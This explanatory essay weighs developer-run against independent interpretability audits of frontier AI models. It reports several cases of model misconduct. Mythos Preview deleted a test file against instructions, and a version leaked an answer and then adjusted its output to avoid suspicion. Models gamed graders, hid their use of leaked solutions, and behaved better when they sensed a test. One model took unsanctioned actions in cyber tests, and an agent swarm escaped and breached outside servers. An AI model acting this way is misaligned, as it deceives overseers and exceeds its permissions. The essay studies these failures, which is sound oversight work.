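# Should interpretability findings about frontier AI models come from developers or independent auditors?

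## What an interpretability finding is and who can produce one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside a trained model to explain what it represents and why it acts as it does. In ordinary testing, someone types a question and judges the model's answer. An interpretability researcher records the numbers the model computes on its way to the answer, and sometimes changes them to see what happens. Safety researchers care about this because the answer alone can mislead, and so can the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

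The most capable AI models, called frontier models, are mostly closed. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can send text to a model and read its response, but the model's internals stay on the company's servers. The people best placed to study those internals therefore work for the company that sells the model, which has a stake in what they find. One option is to accept this and rely on the developer's expertise. Another is to use an independent auditor, a person or body that the developer neither owns nor governs. A compromise is to let the developer investigate and have outsiders check its results. The right choice depends a good deal on what it takes to produce a finding.

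### Weights, activations and probes

An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model, based on measuring or changing the model's internal states. A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. The claim that a model's activations differ between lies and honest mistakes is an interpretability finding, but the claim that the model gave a false answer is not, because it describes only the output.

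A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as whether a reply is a lie. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built several for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They started from 306 true facts and gave the model each fact twice, once under an instruction that called it honest and once under an instruction that called it deceptive. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and recorded the activations on the remaining words of the fact, which were identical in both versions. Subtracting the average "honest" activations from the average "deceptive" ones gives a list of numbers, one per activation, which researchers call a direction. (A common alternative, logistic regression,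 gets its list by fitting a boundary between the two groups.)

Suppose a model had only three activations, and a lie probe multiplied them by 2, −1 and 1, added up the results and flagged the reply as a lie if the sum exceeded a threshold of 1.5. One reply produces the activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Its score is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.0, so the probe flags it. A second reply produces 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, scores 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.7, and is not flagged. A real probe does the same sum over thousands of activations. Researchers often grade it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

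### From correlation to cause

If the probe scores well, that shows only that lies and honest replies left different traces in these examples. Perhaps the lies were mostly about companies and the honest replies mostly about cities, and the direction tracks the topic rather than honesty. Such errors do happen, and Bajwa and Poesio recount that earlier probes for truth failed even on negated sentences.

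Steering goes further than reading activations, because the researcher changes them during a run and watches the output. In the toy model, adding a quarter of the probe's direction (0.5, −0.25 and 0.25) to the second reply's activations turns them into 0.8, 0.25 and 0.85, and raises the score from 0.7 to 2.2. Pushing activations along the probe's own direction always raises its score, so the researcher has to check the model's text to learn whether the direction affects lying. If the model now lies where it had told the truth, and a random push of the same size leaves it honest, the direction plays some causal part in lying. If the model still tells the truth while the probe flags it, the probe was probably picking up a correlate of lying.

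Whole directions are imprecise tools, because a single activation tends to take part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at any moment. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, though the name is their own interpretation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down an established probe for true and false statements in Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

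They then deleted features and counted how often the answer flipped. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe favoured and 1% for random ones. The typical gap was narrower. Over five repetitions with a smaller set, the averages were about 10.5% for features on both lists and 6% for those only the probe favoured. The deletions did not make the model's answers more accurate. Among 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False.

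*Rift* (2026) reports a larger gap between detecting lies and causing them. One direction separated lies from honest answers with a score of 0.93 (on the same scale as AUROC), but adding it to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced a specific false answer in none of eight cases. At moderate strength, the model answered that it was unsure. Eight cases is a small sample, and the direction may still play a role in lying even if adding it isn't enough to produce a specific lie. No general rule predicts which directions will steer a model. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was best for detecting deception and the difference of averages was best for steering it, but the reverse was true for sycophancy, which is deferring to a user's false belief.

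Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic describes how the model searched for login credentials that its task environment lacked. Weakening a feature that researchers had labeled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means to do the task. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model began to refuse. A researcher who had tried only one of these changes would have reached a different conclusion about what the feature does.

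### Evaluation awareness

Much of the current interest in model internals comes from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which may change how it behaves. Anyone who can read a model's reasoning can see when it writes that it seems to be in a test. Detection is harder when the model represents the situation as a test internally but writes nothing about it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview of 0.8% for written awareness and 6.5% for unwritten awareness.

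Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the model's reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Like a steering test, this provides causal evidence, but it involves editing text rather than activations.

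The unwritten kind is harder to measure reliably. Anthropic built a probe for it and found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with its other method, an "activation verbalizer". That method uses a version of the model to turn activations into short plain-language descriptions, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions may include made-up details. The company trusted a result more when both methods picked out the same transcript.

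### What access each method needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the access an auditor can have into several kinds, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) keeps with small changes. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor use the weights, architecture and activations, either directly or through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training data, code, logs, documents and staff.

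| Method | What the investigator needs | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending test prompts and judging the answers | Inputs and outputs | Black-box |
| Studying output probabilities or the raw written reasoning | Some internal information | Grey-box |
| Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder | Activations on many inputs | White-box |
| Steering, or deleting features | The power to change activations during a run | White-box |
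| Tracing a behaviour to the training data | Data and training records | Outside-the-box |

The boundaries between these kinds of access are not always clear. A developer could run a lie probe itself and give the auditor only the scores. The auditor would then have grey-box access and little means of finding out what else the probe responds to. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning, in which the auditor trains the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities, as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box.

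Black-box testing can find failures but cannot show that there are none, however much of it is done. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor could read any number of sample conversations without ruling this out. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust to them, though only as strong as the classifiers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which some features did not lie along a single direction, and in which models produced the same harmful outputs through activation patterns that evaded the probes.

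### The five steps of a finding

Interpretability work involves choosing the question, running the experiment, interpreting the result, deciding what to publish, and acting on the finding. Different parties can control different steps, and in recent practice they have. Several of the clearest examples come from tests of model behaviour, where outsiders have had a larger role, but work on model internals could be divided in the same way.

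Choosing the question is one part of producing a finding. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5, the score was high enough to mean that the awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the system card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. An outsider can identify this missing experiment, but running it takes white-box access.

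The developer also decides who can run experiments on a closed model before its release, unless a law overrides that choice. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But in September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

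Interpretation leaves room for judgement. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The activation verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic trusted the descriptions, suspected that its autoencoder was too small, and noted that it had not tested whether the apparent thought of a grader affected the model's behaviour. Another team might have weighed the two instruments differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the British cyber tests, Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

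Developers and outside testers can also share control over the published wording. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. It worked without pay, using the model's ordinary text interface and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Outside testers can also supply a finding and leave the developer to decide on the remedy. Brundage and colleagues recount that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

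### Who can do the work

A developer's own staff have access to everything, including training data and partly trained versions of the model that outsiders may not know exist. Contractors could work with the same material, but the developer would hire them, choose the question and probably own the results. Rival developers have the skills, and they have built the tools for their own models. But a company would probably not give a competitor access to its weights, and the competitor would gain from a damaging finding.

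Government institutes such as the British and American ones do not depend on developers for income, but they may depend on them for access to the models. Non-profits such as METR may also depend on developers for access. Commercial auditors such as the security company Irregular need paying customers, and the customer may be the company whose model they examine.

Academics can avoid the access problem by working on open-weight models, where they control every step up to publication. The barrier to entry is low enough that four of the six people behind Tiwari and colleagues' study of probes list a high school as their affiliation. But it is hard to carry the results over to closed models, which are probably far larger. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. On the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the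 probes did no better than chance. On models with more than 7 billion, they reached 70 to 80%, and on versions of those with extra training in reasoning, they passed 90%. The study also found from 20 to nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model. The improvement with size is encouraging for probes in general, but it doesn't show how well they would work on any particular frontier model.

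As of late 2026, Anthropic publishes interpretability results on its closed models in its system cards. In June, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that when Claude Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions, the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". The November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on white-box work, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the card.

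Outsiders have had much less to work with. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive model internals, and in May Apollo Research still argued that companies should give evaluators access to activations by default where they suspect evaluation awareness. Some outsiders review only the developers' documents. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre wanted to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, and did not evaluate the models themselves.

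## The case for developers

The case for leaving interpretability to developers is mostly practical. A developer holds the weights, the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It has the computing power to study them and employs the people who built the model. It can start before anyone outside knows the model exists, and it can change the training if it dislikes what it finds. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on. An auditor can advise on these decisions, but the developer has to carry them out.

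In-house work also reduces the risk of leaks, because model weights and training data could leak from any outside party with access to them.

### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic investigated this using the activation verbalizer. In one transcript, its descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any. The most obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated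 into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they later found such pairs in the training data.

An auditor with access only to the activations might have suspected the same thing but could not have confirmed it. An auditor who arrived just before release might never have seen the checkpoints that misbehaved.

Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the bad action. It then had the finished model continue each transcript, and did the same with the base model, which had not yet gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but was deceptive or destructive slightly less often. Anthropic tried to trace these changes to particular internal representations and mostly failed, partly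 because the effect of steering a given feature kept changing during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for key phrases did find a likely cause. This is good evidence that the developer's access is valuable, but not that interpretability is.

Finding the cause of a model's flaw may not always require access to the training data. In a test on a deliberately flawed model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their tool could identify the root cause without searching the data. The agents still needed the model's activations, and the researchers had built the tool from the model's weights.

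Early access also reveals behaviour in versions that the public never gets. Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model then ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number and widened the confidence interval to look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was accidental. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active while the model chose the interval. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version, but that alone doesn't show that interpretability led to the improvement.

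Developers can also compare tests with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well for examiners would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, upwards if the stated purpose was correct and downwards if it was wrong. The study relied on what models wrote and did, not on their activations, but outsiders without production data could not have made the comparison.

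### Measuring unwritten awareness

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview shows what a developer can do with this access. Anthropic used transcripts from automated behavioural audits, in which another model leads the target through simulated scenarios. A language model first discarded the transcripts whose scenarios mentioned evaluation or monitoring, since a target that repeats its instructions has not detected anything. A grader then checked whether each remaining response, or the reasoning before it, mentioned a test.

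Separately, the activation verbalizer described the model's activations at the marker that opens its turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. Anthropic graded these descriptions for signs of awareness of being evaluated, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Each turn could show this awareness in the writing, the activations, both or neither.

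The model showed no sign of awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, an ambiguous sign in 9.4% and a clear sign in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page of notes on the system card, transcribes the breakdown of the 7.6% from Anthropic's chart: 6.5% only in the activations, 0.8% only in the writing and 0.3% in both. So the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the usually quoted 0.8% leaves out the 0.3% with signs in both.

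The breakdown also suggests that the verbalizer misses much of the model's awareness. The model wrote down its suspicion in 1.1% of cases, and the verbalizer found awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all cases). This is probably partly because the verbalizer was applied at a single position before the response began, so it would miss suspicion that arose during reasoning. The true rate of unwritten awareness could therefore be well above 6.5%, but it could also be lower because the verbalizer sometimes invents details.

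To check for false alarms, Anthropic ran the same analysis on 465 transcripts from its internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unwritten awareness, and none showed written awareness. If false alarms were equally rare in the audits, they would explain little of the 6.5%. But coding sessions are calmer than a scenario about shutting the model down, and Anthropic warns that higher-stakes real conversations might produce more false alarms.

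The choice of unit matters even more. Some unwritten awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations, counted as a whole rather than by turn. It also appeared in most investigations, which can include several conversations, although Anthropic thinks this is partly because some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly.

Anthropic's researchers built their second instrument, a probe, with the difference-of-averages method. They used pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with one prompt in each pair adding a statement such as "this is a test". Because the probe and the verbalizer agreed only weakly, Anthropic illustrated its findings with cases that both flagged. In one, the model was playing a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet marketplace when a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation,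 but the verbalizer's description was "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

### Suppressing the awareness

None of this shows whether the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The scenarios with the most awareness that the model did not write down, such as those that threatened it with shutdown, showed no obvious difference in alignment scores. To test for an effect, Anthropic used steering to weaken the model's internal representations of being in a test.

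Working at Microsoft, Abdelnabi and Salem had already studied how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour (*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, 2025). Anyone can try the technique on a model with public weights, but only Anthropic and those it gives access to can try it on Claude.

Anthropic did so on Opus 4.6 and then on an early version of Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, it built three directions, again from pairs of contrasting prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that does not. The second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that behaves the same. The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the model's middle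 layer. Much greater strengths produced garbled or odd text. As a control, they repeated the experiment with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

Steering that weakened Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested made it mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse, with smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. But no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and power-seeking and self-preservation barely changed. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

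The results most naturally suggest that part of the model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising that it is being tested. Alternatively, the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with something like general suspicion of the user. Weakening it would then make the model more willing to help with misuse, even if the model behaves the same in tests and in real use. That would fit the results, since misuse rose most and the behaviours that don't depend on a suspicious user hardly changed. The train directions cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they are unrelated to both test recognition and suspicion.

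Apollo Research also reports an increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour for Opus 4.6. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that the model showed almost no awareness to suppress on six of the nine alignment tests in that experiment. On the other three, written and unwritten awareness both fell steadily as the researchers tried harder to suppress it.

### Natural language autoencoders

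The verbalizer is one half of what Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder. The other half is the reconstructor, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one token's activations, *h*, and writes a description of them. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate of the activations, *ĥ*. The researchers train the pair to minimize the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*.

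Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) ÷ (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If a reconstructor's average error were 3 and the error from guessing the mean were 10, its FVE would be 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

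This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. False details are still common, such as naming a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Broad themes and claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable, but the researchers could check this only for claims about the text in front of the model, and nobody can check claims about what the model believes in the same way.

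For evaluation awareness, the researchers settled for an indirect check on Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. This flagged two of 50 Claude Code transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 safety and capability tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

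On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the tool detected less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests or conditions, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

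The same caution applies to a figure of 16% that Apollo Research cites from this work, for awareness that the model never put in writing. Apollo doesn't name the test behind the figure, and rates differ a lot between tests. Small errors also add up, because a transcript counts if the tool flags any one of 50 tokens. If the tool wrongly flagged just 0.35% of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 16% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The Claude Code result suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, but it comes from only 50 transcripts.

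### What current system cards report

Anthropic has continued this work in its later system cards. In a blog post on the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the vendor Digital Applied (2026) reports on training in coding environments where the model had a high chance of gaming its grader. About 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited it. The awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

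Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more exploratory approach. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder and had it look for places where the model's internal state differed from its words. Claude sorted the results into groups, and people reviewed them. The card lists ten patterns. In one, the model leaves out a caveat it internally treats as important. In another, it takes a consequential step the user never requested, while internally representing the user as having approved it.

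Anthropic concludes that none of the ten patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. It gives no rates, so a reader cannot tell whether a pattern turned up twice or in hundreds of transcripts. Rates would have been hard to interpret, because the investigator looked only at transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Early access is one of a developer's main advantages, but here it means the published evidence concerns a model that nobody outside Anthropic will use. The suppression experiment on Mythos Preview has the same limitation.

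The November card for Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of 43% of audit transcripts, as mentioned earlier, along with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Requiring awareness to connect to a concrete choice is much stricter than requiring a sign of awareness at one token, yet the stricter condition produces the highest figure below.

| Model | Unit | What counts as awareness | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
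| Mythos Preview | Turns | The verbalizer's description suggests a test, but the writing does not | 6.5% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
| Mythos Preview | Conversations | At least some unwritten awareness | 28.7% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Transcripts | Any of 50 token descriptions mentions a test | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts | A judge links awareness to a concrete choice | 43% | cheema |

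These figures cannot establish a rising trend because the models, units and definitions all differ. The November comparison between models is more informative because Anthropic used one scale for all of them. Even so, cheema finds the wording confusing and the disclosure incomplete, which makes it hard to tell how common the awareness is.

Anthropic's record may not be typical of the industry. Simula found that the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more information than OpenAI's and Google's cards about how models compare and whether test answers had leaked into the training data. However, some of the card's headline results depend on internal testing frameworks or configurations that outsiders cannot use.

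### Better access and better findings

Access limits what an investigator can find out, but the public sees only what the investigator chooses to study and report. For example, cheema found a gap in the 5.2 card on how awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic already had a method for estimating this effect, because it had suppressed the awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Two days after the release, an outsider published a partial answer using only text. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little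 difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one environment, and telling a model about a test is not the same as the model noticing one. A suppression experiment would be better evidence of what unprompted awareness does. But peralice's result gives a direction and a size, and an outsider with no special access produced it.

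Apollo Research, by contrast, sees Anthropic's suppression experiments as a reason to give outside evaluators white-box access too. If a developer needs to steer a model away from evaluation awareness to test it properly, Apollo argues, outside evaluators need the same ability. Anthropic has released the training code for its autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can study the tool on those models, but they still can't use it on Claude.

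### Publishing bad news

The developers' case also depends on trust that a company with a stake in the result will report it fairly. In support, Anthropic can point to the many unfavourable findings it has published about its own models. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. In coding tasks where the solution had leaked into its files, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

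Publishing unfavourable results shows that a developer doesn't hide all of them, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer hides none. Suppose one company finds 12 unfavourable results and publishes them all, while another finds 15 and withholds the worst three. Readers see 12 from each, so they can't tell from the count which company withheld results. To find out, they would need a list of every analysis each company had planned or run, and someone able to check that the list was complete.

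Some disclosures also damage the company more than others. When a model recognises a benchmark and decrypts the answers, its score becomes worthless, but the incident also demonstrates its abilities. Admitting misbehaviour in an early snapshot does little damage if the released version behaves better. Anthropic made a more damaging admission when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change that its August 2026 risk report discusses and the September card repeats. However, the company attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it had found inside the model.

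## The case for independent auditors

The case for independent auditors rests mainly on the developer's conflict of interest:

1. A developer gains if its model looks safe.
2. Interpretability research leaves many choices to the people who do it.
3. Readers see only the analyses that the developer publishes.
4. A developer's favourable report is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from someone with no stake in the result.

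Researchers who hope their company's model is safe may accept a reassuring result at once but check an alarming one three more times. This can bias their findings even if nobody lies.

### The developer's stake

A developer whose model looks safe can release it sooner and sell it to cautious customers. But the developer suffers if the model later does harm, and many of its researchers joined because they worry about such harm. On this view, the company has good reason to find out whether its model is safe.

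Developers have good reason to look for flaws in their models, but less reason to publish what they find. A company that discovers a flaw can fix as much of it as possible, release the model and leave the flaw out of the system card. It then gets most of the benefit of knowing about the flaw without the embarrassment of disclosing it. The company also suffers only part of the harm from a mistake, because a dangerous model can hurt people who never bought it.

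*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of companies acting against their own researchers. Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These cases show that suppression happens, but not how often, and neither concerns interpretability. The best-known measurements of sponsorship bias come from drug trials, and how far they apply to AI is a matter of judgement.

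### Choices in the analysis

An innocent choice about what to count can greatly change a finding. In Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, the model's unwritten awareness of being tested looks over four times as common when counted by conversation instead of by turn. Both figures are correct, and Anthropic published both, but a company that wanted to reassure its readers could have published only the lower one.

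The choice of question matters too. Raji and colleagues note that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of focusing on forms of fairness that were easy to measure while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked.

One could object that outsiders have to make choices as well. They do, and they often disagree. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Still, there is a difference between disagreement and bias. If several auditors have no stake in the result, their errors should partly cancel out, whereas the errors of a developer's staff are more likely to lean the same way. (Training and peer review also made the inspectors more consistent.)

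A developer could reduce the problem by writing down its choices in advance. This would work well for experiments like Anthropic's suppression experiment, where the researchers could fix the directions, steering strengths and measures of misbehaviour before they started, but less well for the exploratory search in the September system card, where the investigator was looking for patterns nobody had thought of. Someone outside the company would also have to hold the plan and compare it with what the company published.

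### Analyses that readers never see

Developers can reply that they already disclose a lot, including many unflattering results. Outsiders can also notice omissions, as cheema did with the Mythos 5.2 card.

But cheema could notice that gap only because the card reported the model's evaluation awareness. If a company drops a whole line of research, readers have nothing to alert them. Its employees would know, but they depend on the company for their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for the public to learn what happens between a developer's staff and an outside auditor.

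In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang was a program manager.

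On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal broke the story that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

OpenAI's statements are less specific. The company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

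Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) say that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They describe three rather different situations:

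- Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies for the investigation while the company was still developing them.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

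They also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The public can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has given few details, possibly for legal reasons, and the researchers are defending their reputations. Both accounts may be partly right, because if the rules were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have followed them as he understood them and still have broken them in the company's view. The letter does not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a finding about a model's internals, so the case is not an example of selective reporting.

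The dismissals bear on whether employees can make up for what a developer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who don't know what they are allowed to disclose will probably share less with auditors. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November, lists as one of four organisations with staff working inside the company. Whether OpenAI has restricted outside auditors is harder to judge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently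 much more restrictive.

### How much weaker the evidence is

A made-up example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and an interpretability analysis finds nothing wrong with 90% of honest models and 30% of deceptive ones.

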